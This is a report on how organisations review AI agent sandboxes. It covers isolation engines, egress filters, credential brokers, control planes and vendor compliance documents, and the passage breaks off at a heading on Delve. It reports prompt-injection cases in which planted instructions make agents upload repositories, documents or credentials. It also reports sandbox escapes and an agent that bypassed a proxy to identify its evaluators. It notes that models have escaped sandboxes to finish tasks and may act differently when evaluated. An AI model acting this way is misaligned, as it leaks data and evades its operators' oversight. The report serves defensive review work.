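# Security review of AI agent sandboxes, and whether internal procurement can replace an external audit

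## What an agent sandbox is and who checks it before use

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, reading and writing files, and calling other software. It chooses each step based on the result of the last. An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the agent runs its code and tools, meant to limit what the agent can reach. Many organisations rent their sandboxes from a cloud provider, which runs them on machines shared by many customers. Before an agent gets passwords, keys or access to live systems, somebody has to judge whether the sandbox can contain it. That may be a procurement officer, the organisation's own security team, an accountant or an outside specialist, and each checks quite different things.

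In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) distinguishes seven layers of sandboxing, including compute isolation, limits on file and network access, data handling and monitoring. A supplier can truthfully call its product a sandbox while leaving several of these layers to the customer, so a buyer can't tell from the word alone which ones the product covers.

### A coding agent at work

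Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its billing software. *Cloud environments*, OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agent, describes the steps. OpenAI's systems start a container (one kind of isolated environment) and copy in the company's repository, which holds its source code and the history of changes. A setup script installs packages, the outside software that the billing program needs. The agent then runs commands in a loop, edits code, runs the tests and tries to check its own work. When it finishes, it shows the changed lines, and a person decides whether to open a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main code.

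The setup script has internet access, but the agent has none unless the customer switches it on. OpenAI decrypts stored secrets only for the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they run, stay in place for the whole task. So even when OpenAI's product works as designed, the agent can read a password that a developer has saved as a variable instead of a secret.

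Then the company wants the agent to push its own changes, which requires a repository token, a string of characters that lets its holder act on the repository. Later it wants the agent to try the fix against real systems, which requires a cloud role, a set of permissions in the company's cloud account that a program can assume. The agent can use the token to alter code that customers will run, and a broad enough role to read or delete their records. The sandbox may be the same, but a failure would now do far more damage.

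### Three isolation boundaries

The isolation boundary separates a sandbox from the machine it runs on (the host) and from other customers. Providers commonly build it in one of three ways, which differ in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and programs use system calls to request these resources from it.

A container gives each workload its own view of files, processes and network, but all the workloads share the host's kernel. The provider can block some system calls, but strict filtering will break customers' programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 different system calls to run without problems. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation tool, describe a workload that shares the host kernel in this way as "only one system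 call away from host compromise". Both they and Agache and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, have alternatives to promote, but the dependence on a single kernel that they describe follows from how containers work.

gVisor itself is a user-space kernel: a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the agent's code and the host. It intercepts each system call and handles it in its own code. If a program in the sandbox asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in a table of its own and makes no call to the host at all. Other requests do need the host, and for those gVisor makes a restricted set of calls on its own account. The sandbox still depends on the host kernel, then, but through a much narrower opening, and an attacker would have to defeat both kernels to get out.

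A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. In the Firecracker design of Agache and colleagues, the host treats that kernel as untrusted. The processor's virtualisation features and a small monitoring program restrict what the kernel can access. The monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaces. Sandboxes on the same host share its physical hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that the hosted agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use microVMs.

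How safe a sandbox is depends on more than which of these three it uses. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system more secure, because much depends on the supporting code that the host exposes. None of the three removes side channels, through which one program infers another's data from traces the other leaves in the processor they share.

### What the boundary leaves open

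An agent that can send data anywhere can leak it without escaping the sandbox. Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox, and an egress allowlist names the only destinations permitted. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without such control "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle is writing for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with a firewall, but the argument does not depend on the product. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report or a package that the agent reads as part of its task. The instruction can make the agent upload the repository to an outside server, even though the microVM is still isolating the process correctly.

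Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes in *How we contain Claude across products* that each entry on an allowlist grants every function available at that address. The company had to let one of its agents reach Anthropic's own servers for the product to work. An outside party showed that instructions planted in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that permitted address to an attacker's account.

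Credentials need separate treatment because any code in the sandbox can read a secret stored there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that keeping the secret in a vault does not help if the customer then copies it into the agent's environment. The usual remedy is a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that uses the secret on the agent's behalf so the agent never holds it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for repositories. The program inside the sandbox holds only a limited credential. When it tries to push code, the broker checks that the credential is valid and that the push goes to the branch the customer configured, and only then attaches the real token.

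For the billing agent, this means nobody can steal the repository token from inside the sandbox, and a misled agent can write to only one branch, though it can still write bad code there. A broker protects the secret and can narrow its use, but the agent can misuse whatever authority remains. The cloud role poses the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* advises customers to give the agent's account minimal permissions and to route sensitive access through the broker where possible.

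The control plane is the set of provider systems that create, configure, monitor and delete sandboxes. Reviewers can easily overlook it because the agent does its work without it. Vercel, for example, lets a customer replace a running sandbox's network policy with a single command, which is useful for cutting off internet access after packages are installed. Anyone who obtains the key for that command could presumably also use it to open the network. A reviewer therefore has to ask who holds the control-plane keys and whether any of them are stored inside the sandbox.

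### Who answers for what

Providers and customers divide these duties. Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Responsibility*, which covers its agent sandbox, makes the provider responsible for isolating sandboxes, managing their life cycles and authenticating callers to the control plane. The customer decides what code may run and which files, variables, networks and cloud resources it can reach. Alibaba Cloud warns that if a customer exposes production secrets to untrusted code, the secrets can leak even though the code runs inside the sandbox.

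The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, divides responsibility between provider and customer in much the same way as the provider, which has an obvious interest in that division. Its advice to executives on cloud services says that the customer always keeps some of the duties and carries the risk to its data, whatever the contract assigns to the provider. It has executives ask whether the procurement team gets security requirements into the contract, and ask the cyber security team whether the organisation meets its own security responsibilities for each service. A signed contract with excellent clauses shows that the requirements were included, but not that the organisation meets its own responsibilities.

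An agent often involves more than two parties, since one company may supply the model, another the sandbox, and a third the application that connects them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) divides the controls among five such roles and names an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability.

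### Why ordinary software buying fits badly

A sandbox supplier delivers an environment for code that comes later, from the agent and the packages it installs, and often neither the supplier nor the customer has read that code. A supplier of accounting software, by contrast, wrote or chose the code, can answer questions about it, and delivers a program that follows fixed paths. Because sandbox customers share hardware, each relies on the sandbox's boundary to contain other customers' unread code as well as its own.

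Approval also becomes outdated quickly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that tools and agents may load new packages as they run, and that a permission checked only at start-up can later be out of date. In one of its scenarios, an organization reviews an AI purchasing agent's broad access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

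Unlike most software, an agent may itself look for a way round a restriction. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Prasakis therefore treats the agent as the adversary when designing a sandbox, whatever the reason for its behaviour. The national agencies also warn that agents may act differently during evaluation, so a well-behaved trial run is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

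Human supervision makes up for less of this than one might hope. When Anthropic's coding tool asked users to approve individual actions, they approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the company found that users paid less attention as requests accumulated. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure does not measure carelessness. In a more direct test, an internal exercise, a researcher got an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent cloud credentials from the employee's machine to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped it.

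The existing process is still useful. The same agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, and questions about access control, incident response and contract terms apply to a sandbox as they do to any cloud service. But a buyer can get good answers to all of these questions and still not know whether the billing agent can reach the internet.

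### The kinds of review

A sandbox may get any of six reviews before use. In a vendor questionnaire, the supplier answers a buyer's security questions about itself. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, gives an accountant's opinion on the supplier's stated controls. In internal approval, the buyer's own procurement, supplier-risk, legal and security staff decide whether to permit the sandbox. A configuration check tests directly whether a setting is in force, for example by trying to reach the internet from a sandbox that should have no connection. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An external review is a technical examination by people who do not sell, run or approve the sandbox.

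These reviews also differ in what they examine. Some examine a provider, checking whether its isolation is sound and whether it protects its control plane. Others examine one deployment, meaning this customer's settings, for this agent, with these credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre divides its cloud guidance the same way. In UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes guidance on secure use of cloud*, one of the Centre's researchers explains that the Centre expects broadly similar things of any cloud provider, whereas secure use depends heavily on the kind of service.

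Good isolation does not guarantee safe settings, as Codex shows. In OpenAI's own cloud, the agent starts without internet access. In E2B's ready-made Codex sandbox, the agent can reach the open internet until the customer adds network rules, and E2B states this default plainly. A buyer could examine E2B's isolation, find nothing wrong, and still deploy the billing agent with open internet access. Conversely, a customer can confirm from inside the sandbox that every setting is correct and still miss a flaw in the provider's host or control plane.

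The national agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures, along with penetration tests aimed at agents. This recommendation does not establish what an outsider would find that a competent internal team would miss. One review can replace another only if it could have found the same faults. Since a purchase normally goes through internal approval anyway, the company must decide whether that approval is enough or whether someone from outside needs to examine the sandbox before the company hands over the repository token and the cloud role.

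## Setting the scope: the parts of a sandbox that can fail

Before anyone can judge the billing agent's sandbox, the company needs a written scope that lists the parts under review and the connections between them. Without one, a reviewer can examine the virtual machine carefully and never look at the package service beside it. Guidance from AI Engineer on isolating code recommends describing a sandbox through "enforceable claims, not a technology label", and pairs each claim with the evidence it requires. For example, "No network traffic leaves directly" is a claim, unlike the label "It runs in a microVM", and the evidence for it is a test in which the sandbox tries to connect and fails.

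### The AI Security Institute's guidance

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents in sandboxes to test what advanced models can do. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, sets out a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. The host axis covers whether the model can escape to the machine underneath or compromise it, and the network axis covers which outside systems it can reach. Because the axes are rated separately, a reviewer can see that a sandbox has an open internet connection even if its virtual machine is strong.

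AISI released the protocol with three plug-ins for Inspect, its open-source testing program. Evaluators can use Docker Compose containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for more complex environments, or full Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk work. Inspect always stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. AISI acknowledged that an agent might one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, so the path from the sandbox back to Inspect also needs review.

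In June 2026 AISI followed this with an Engineering Playbook, which again matches containment to the risk of the work. Both documents are about evaluations, but a company's coding agent also changes a live repository and leaves files that other programs will use. A review of that agent's sandbox therefore has to cover more than the three axes.

### The isolation engine

The isolation engine is the software that must stop code in the sandbox from reading or changing anything on the host or in other customers' sandboxes. The useful evidence is the engine's exact version, its record of known flaws, how quickly the provider installs fixes, and the results of supervised attempts to escape the sandbox.

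Inspecting a sandbox from the inside can give a misleading impression of how isolated it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, runs its evaluations on a platform called Hawk. *Isolation Levels*, part of Hawk's documentation, warns that a gVisor sandbox can look less isolated than an ordinary container because some sensitive interfaces appear open. These interfaces are gVisor's imitations, and writes to them never reach the host. METR advises judging an escape test by whether the agent reached the host.

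In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) made the most detailed public comparison of engines so far. They installed five products on one Linux server with default settings. To measure attack surface, they checked which of 14 kernel features used in past attacks were reachable by code in the sandbox. To measure leakage, they ran 28 probes for details of the host. They also counted the security flaws published for each engine in the 24 months to May 2026 and measured how far each product lagged behind its engine's latest fixes. They ran no exploits and chose not to combine the results into one score.

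| Product and engine | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Published engine flaws (escape-class) | Engine version in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor (user-space kernel) | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona (runc container) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
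| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

An escape-class flaw could let code in the sandbox affect the host. The first column of figures measures how much of the kernel that code can reach, which is much weaker than showing that the code can exploit it. Even so, the figures show that a microVM doesn't guarantee a small attack surface. Arrakis came last partly because its default image lets ordinary programs in the sandbox use the processor's virtualisation features.

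Leakage followed the type of engine more closely. Daytona's container shares the host's kernel, so it exposed details such as the host's processor model, memory size, kernel version and disk serial numbers. These details help an attacker work out which flaws the host still has, and the serial numbers permanently identify the machine.

The flaw counts need more caution. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude libkrun, whose count is zero, from their ranking because they found no public sign that anyone had searched it thoroughly. They also looked at fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. Of the five engines, only gVisor has a continuous fuzzer with public results. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing test for the component where an escape-class flaw later turned up, but their automated checks only confirmed that the test compiled. An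 outside auditor found the flaw by hand. A supplier in that position could truthfully tell a buyer that it had fuzzing tests for the component.

The engines' developers released fixes promptly. Apart from one old case, the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released each fix on the day they announced the flaw, or close to it. gVisor's developers shipped four recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public. Some products built on the engines were slow to adopt fixes. Arrakis kept one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. E2B's self-hosted edition left a serious Firecracker flaw unpatched for at least 44 days. Daytona, which did worst on most other measures, was up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't tell which version E2B's hosted service was running, so a buyer would have to ask E2B.

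They also checked whether an operator could add seven standard Linux protections. Daytona blocked five of them unless the operator changed its source code, while the three microVM products blocked none. This result is less certain because much of it was inferred from source code, not tested with the protections switched on.

The study omits much that matters to the billing company. It assumes that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines, so it doesn't test isolation between customers, side channels or the control plane. It leaves egress controls, the handling of secrets and the supply of sandbox images to later work. A company renting a shared sandbox therefore can't use it to judge whether another customer could break in.

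Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that a flaw in the host's kernel endangers microVMs only if the virtual machine software is also flawed. A later finding undercuts this assumption. In August 2026 Vercel offered rewards for breaking its sandbox, which uses Firecracker. In October its chief executive confirmed an escape from a guest machine to the host, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). He attributed the escape to a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo, the researcher who found the flaw, places it in the host kernel's networking code instead and says that Vercel notified other affected providers. The host's kernel therefore belongs in the scope even when every sandbox has its own kernel.

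### The egress filter

The egress filter must block all traffic except to destinations on the allowlist, whatever protocol the agent tries. A reviewer needs the rules read back from the running sandbox and a record showing that forbidden connections failed. A copy of the intended rules is weaker evidence. The obvious failure is a connection to an unapproved address, but data can also leave through an approved one, as happened with Anthropic's agent.

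In October 2026 AIR, a security start-up, disclosed a flaw of the second kind in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involved the handling of digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. An approved server could end up passing data to an unapproved one, although the sandbox itself never contacted the second server. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

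AIR's co-founder told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to her request for comment, so this account comes from AIR alone. The filter's settings could have been entirely correct. The sandbox would probably have passed a configuration check that tried a few forbidden addresses, because finding the flaw required studying what approved servers do after the sandbox contacts them.

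Some traffic never passes through the filter. Model suppliers offer tools such as web search and code execution that run on their own servers, and METR points out that a sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools. It advises treating access to such a tool as network access. If the billing company blocks the internet but leaves the model's web search on, the agent can still send information out in a search query.

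The scope should also specify who may change the allowlist. At METR's stricter setting, only the configuration for the whole evaluation can grant internet access, and the platform refuses to start a task whose files request access that the configuration doesn't allow. At its standard setting, each task's files determine its network access. The stricter setting is much safer for a coding agent, since the agent may be able to edit those files.

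### Services the agent may call

A sealed sandbox usually needs a few services, such as a package mirror that holds the company's copies of outside software, a cache that keeps files builds use repeatedly, and a proxy that forwards approved requests. Each of these programs has its own flaws and network access. Each service must perform only the operations the agent needs, and the agent must not be able to use the service's wider access. The reviewer should ask for each service's version, account permissions and outbound network rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted evaluation through flaws in a package service they could reach, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026).

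A service can also reveal too much while working normally. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI describes putting an open-source agent in a sandbox with no outside access except through internal proxies to language models, and telling it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI from domain names in network settings and certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. One request to an internal service returned more than a thousand model names, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of AISI's research.

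AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to outside services. None of this required breaking the isolation engine. For the billing agent, the equivalent check is to list everything each permitted service will return, including records unrelated to billing.

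Tools can sit outside the sandbox too. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a microVM, and Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers that protect the developer's machine: the hypervisor, network, Docker Engine, workspace and credential proxy. But an agent can also call tool servers that run on that machine, outside the microVM. Docker tells customers to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host. The microVM doesn't restrict them, so a reviewer has to examine each one separately.

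### Credentials

The agent must not be able to read a secret it doesn't need, and a credential broker must use each secret only for approved operations at approved destinations. To show this, the company needs an inventory of the variables, files and folders in the sandbox, the broker's rules, and the permissions of the account each secret opens. This part of the sandbox fails if someone steals a secret or if the agent or anyone else misuses the access it gives.

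Pillar Security, which researches flaws in AI agents, reviewed 14 sandbox products in February 2026. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) conclude that a microVM holding cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same credentials. This is true for the credentials, but the microVM still protects the host and other customers better. Cohen and Fogel call the choice of a sandbox "architecture, not procurement", because the threats it must withstand and the access placed inside it matter more than the type of isolation. A procurement officer can compare isolation types from product descriptions, but only the company knows what its developers will put inside the sandbox.

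Brokers can fail too. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious agent kit, once a developer had approved it, send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. Searching the sandbox for secrets probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the flaw lay in where the real key could go. The reviewer should therefore check which destinations the broker will send the repository token to, and whether anything the agent installs can change them.

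### Shared storage and snapshots

Sandboxes often save time by sharing storage or starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier sandbox. What one task writes should not reach another task or customer unless someone has chosen to share it. The evidence for this is a list of everything that remains after a task ends, showing who can open each item and when the provider deletes it.

Suppose the billing agent's setup script writes a package-service password into a settings file. A snapshot taken afterwards will carry the password into every sandbox started from it, even if the provider has removed the original secret. A shared cache can spread harm in a similar way if a misled agent saves an altered package and the next agent installs it. Docker says that changes in its shared store of agent skills are visible to the other sandboxes using that store.

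A single storage test may not be enough. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that some of Daytona's disk results changed between runs, depending on which storage devices earlier activity on the host had left attached. They have not yet tested whether a device attached in one sandbox could become visible in another. A reviewer should therefore repeat storage checks after other sandboxes have been running, because a freshly installed system may give a cleaner result.

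### The control plane

The control plane creates, changes and deletes sandboxes. Only named people and systems should be able to use it, and the agent must have no way to use their keys. If the control plane fails, someone may open the network or attach private storage even though the isolation engine is working correctly. The company can document its own side with a list of key holders, their permissions and a log of changes. It can't inspect the provider's side directly, so it depends on reports from the provider or an outside examiner.

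New features can also enlarge the scope after approval. In October, Vercel (2026) announced that sandboxes could join a team's dedicated network and reach private resources in the team's Amazon cloud account. This connection can give an agent access to internal systems, and an approval from September would not have covered it. Someone therefore has to date the scope and reopen it whenever a new connection is added.

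If an upgrade adds a sandbox setting, METR's platform rejects it until somebody has reviewed it. The stricter level also stops a run when it can't apply one of its controls, instead of starting a weaker sandbox without warning. There are deliberate exceptions. For example, if a user permits graphics processors at that level, the parts of the sandbox that use them run as ordinary containers on the host's kernel. A buyer should ask any provider which options have a similar effect.

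### Programs that read the agent's files later

Code editors, version-control tools, security scanners and build systems may open files that the agent has written, and they must treat those files as untrusted. To check this, a reviewer lists every program that touches the agent's files and finds out what each one runs or loads automatically. A program that trusts one of these files may carry out the agent's instructions with a developer's permissions.

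Pillar Security found this pattern repeatedly. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July, describes seven security issues across four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

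The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had issued patches and that Google had downgraded its two issues. Pillar has an interest in publicising such risks, but the patches are good evidence that the findings were real. Google's decision shows that a vendor may consider a fault less serious than the people who found it do, in which case customers may have to protect themselves.

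Pillar studied coding tools on developers' computers. The billing agent works in the cloud, but the same kinds of programs use its files. When it pushes a branch, the company's build system may run the new code with credentials the agent never had. A developer may also download the branch to a laptop, where an editor loads the settings stored in the branch.

Agents will later read some of the files that an earlier agent changed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and agent instruction files as places where an attacker can hide instructions. If an agent alters an instruction file and a developer merges the change, later agents will treat it as guidance from the company.

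The sandbox provider doesn't control these programs and may not know they exist. An outside specialist who examines only the sandbox will miss them too. The company's own engineers are better placed to list them, though they may be too used to their build system to question what it trusts.

### A one-page scope for the billing agent

The University of Cambridge gives its staff a short version of such a scope for Docker Sandboxes. A two-column table lists what is available inside the sandbox, such as the project's files and limited network access, and what isn't, such as host processes and secrets that nobody has explicitly passed in. The table is easy to read and would suit a procurement officer. A company deciding on production access also needs to know who owns each connection, meaning who can change it and has to produce the evidence.

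The scope below assumes that the company rents a microVM sandbox from one supplier and a model from another, and runs its own package mirror and credential broker. Where two parties share a connection, the scope lists both, because each could otherwise assume the other has checked the connection. The scope excludes side channels and the quality of the agent's code, which need different tests.

| Connection | What must hold | Owner |
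|---|---|---|
| Agent's code to the host and other customers' sandboxes | The code cannot read or change anything outside its own microVM | Sandbox provider |
| Sandbox to the internet | Traffic reaches only the destinations on the allowlist | Provider for the filter; company's platform team for the list |
| Sandbox to the package mirror | The agent can download approved packages and do nothing else | Company's platform team |
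| Agent to the model supplier | Web search and other supplier-run tools stay off unless the company approves them | Model supplier for the tools; company's platform team for the settings |
| Credential broker to the repository | The agent never holds the token and can write to only one branch | Company's security team |
| Credential broker to the cloud account | The role permits only the billing operations that the task needs | Company's cloud team and the manager of the billing system |
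| Sandbox to caches and snapshots | No secrets or altered packages pass to later tasks | Provider for separation and deletion; platform team for what it saves |
| Company to the control plane | Only named staff can change a sandbox, and the agent cannot use their keys | Provider for the service; platform team for the keys |
| Agent's branch to the build system | New code runs without production credentials until a person has approved it | Company's engineering team |
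| Agent's branch to developers' computers | Editors and other tools run nothing from the branch automatically | Company's engineering team |

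## Reading vendor questionnaires and compliance certificates

The sandbox provider owns or shares four of the ten connections in the billing agent's scope. To check those four, the company first asks the provider for documents. Established providers usually keep a standard set ready: a completed security questionnaire, a SOC 2 report and perhaps an ISO 27001 certificate.

| Document | Who sets the questions or criteria | Who checks the answers | Period covered |
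|---|---|---|---|
| CAIQ | Cloud Security Alliance | Nobody outside the provider, at the basic level | The day the provider answers |
| SIG | Shared Assessments, a membership organisation | The buyer, if it chooses to | The day the supplier answers |
| SOC 2 Type I | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | AICPA | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | A period of months, often a year |
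| ISO 27001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | A certification body that the supplier hires | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits |

### What the questionnaires ask about isolation

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Level 1* (2026) contains the current CAIQ, a yes/no questionnaire about a cloud provider's controls. The provider answers the questions itself and submits its answers to the alliance's registry, where buyers can read them. In *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*, Skoutaris (2025) counts 283 questions aligned with 207 controls.

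The control closest to sandbox isolation requires the provider to keep each customer's access "appropriately segmented and segregated", but "appropriately" is open to interpretation. The guidance for the control's previous version, which csf.tools' *IVS-06* reproduces, allows anything from "total isolation" to partial logical separation. A provider can answer yes whether it gives every sandbox its own virtual machine or separates its customers much more loosely.

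Buyers may also read too much into that "yes". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that matches security controls to attack techniques, lists the same control as a defence against data leaving through unexpected network protocols, but it assumes that the provider has configured firewalls to restrict outbound traffic. A provider could separate its customers perfectly without restricting where they can send data.

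The alliance also has an AI version of the questionnaire, which suits the billing company better. It has 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*), and one of the underlying controls requires sandboxing for AI tools and plug-ins. At Level 1 the provider assesses itself, and Level 2 adds a third-party audit, so a buyer should ask which level the provider has reached.

Even an audit depends on what the auditor looks for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) is quite demanding about sandboxing and directs auditors to evidence from tests of the virtual machine boundary, container escapes and network separation. A separate control requires limiting agents to the tools they need, but its five checks concern user consent, identity records and service agreements. An auditor could complete all five without finding out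 which tools an agent can use. The alliance does tell auditors to apply their own judgement, and a good auditor would presumably notice the gap.

The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire covers much more than cloud services. Shared Assessments' *The 2025 Standardized Information Gathering Questionnaire (SIG)* describes versions with 128 questions for basic checks, 627 for suppliers that handle sensitive data, and 1,936 in the full set. A corporate licence costs $7,000 a year. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 subject areas, from human resources to network security. None is devoted to isolating code that customers run, so the relevant questions would have to come under broader headings such as cloud services.

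One of the 21 areas is artificial intelligence, which may reassure a procurement officer more than it should. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) announced that the 2026 edition would refer to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and presented this as a way to assess whether a supplier's AI practices are fair, transparent and accountable. Those are reasonable questions for a model supplier, but the answers won't show whether the billing company's agent can reach the host. Buyers can, however, customise the SIG to ask about this directly.

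### Reading a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is based on general criteria from the AICPA, on subjects such as access and monitoring, rather than a fixed list of questions. The supplier chooses controls to meet the criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the supplier and its auditor then judge whether those controls materially meet them. The AICPA updated its guidance on the criteria in 2022 but didn't change the criteria, according to EY (2022). The criteria don't require anyone to try escaping from a sandbox, so a report covers escape tests only if the supplier made them one of its controls.

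A SOC 2 Type I report assesses whether controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, so it's much more useful. E2B's *Security and compliance* is unusually clear about the difference and the limits of E2B's own Type II report. It states that SOC 2 "does not certify a product" and that the auditor tested E2B's controls and found them operating as described. Customers can read the full report after signing a confidentiality agreement.

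The billing company should begin with the system description, which sets out what the auditor examined. The supplier's management is responsible for writing it, as the audit firm Linford & Co points out. The company needs to find the exact product it plans to rent there. E2B, for example, offers sandboxes on its own service and also installs them in a customer's cloud account. For the second arrangement, E2B states that its report covers its software and control plane, while the customer remains responsible for the cloud account and its compliance. Sandbox traffic, snapshots, logs and storage all stay in that account, so E2B's report does not show that the customer's storage is secure.

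The description should also show which other suppliers the service depends on. According to a Department of Labor (2022) document, management may include those suppliers' controls in the examination or carve them out, in which case the report describes what the other supplier does but leaves out its controls. E2B's own service runs on Google Cloud. If E2B's report carves Google out, the billing company will also need Google's report and should check that it covers the same services and roughly the same months.

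The auditor's opinion assumes that customers supply some controls themselves, such as protecting their keys and removing access when staff leave. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, calls these complementary user entity controls. Procurement staff can easily skip the list because it appears in a document about another company, but it may be the most practical page in the report for the billing company. For example, E2B's Codex sandbox starts with open internet access, and its auditor has no reason to fail E2B if a customer leaves that access open.

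Most of a Type II report is a table listing each control, the auditor's test of it, and the result. For controls that staff carry out repeatedly, the auditor usually checks a sample. If engineers made 400 changes during the year, the auditor might pick 25 and look for an approval on each. Sampling works well for checking whether people follow a procedure. It's much less help with a flaw in the isolation engine, which would be present in every sandbox and wouldn't show up in any approval record.

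The auditor reports control failures as exceptions. Open Exam Prep advises readers to weigh their cause, frequency and severity, and their effect on what the control was meant to achieve. Two late staff reviews may not matter much, but an engineer who kept control-plane access after leaving the company would matter a great deal, even if the auditor still gave a favourable overall opinion. The supplier can add an explanation of an exception, but the buyer should ask for evidence that the problem has been fixed.

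Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a Firecracker fix came late to E2B's self-hosted edition. A buyer using the table to check for this problem, for example, can look for a patching control in the report, check its deadline, and ask whether the auditor's sample included Firecracker. A control that covers only staff laptops and ordinary servers could pass every test while the isolation engine missed security fixes.

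Finally, the buyer should check which dates the audit covers. E2B issues a bridge letter for the gap between the end of one audit period and the next report. In a bridge letter, the supplier describes changes since the audit, normally without new tests by the auditor. A sandbox feature released last month may therefore not appear in any audited document.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

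An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages security. The certification body checks that the supplier assesses its risks, chooses controls, and reviews how well they work. An annex to the standard lists controls to choose from, including one on separating networks. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, describes that control as grouping systems into zones by risk and managing traffic between them. A supplier could do this properly and still run an outdated isolation engine inside one of the zones.

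The certificate often gives the scope in a single sentence, and the billing company should check that this sentence includes the hosted sandbox. The company should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the annex controls it uses and explains why it left others out. Without that list, the company can't tell whether the supplier's auditor looked at network separation.

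### The accusations against Delve

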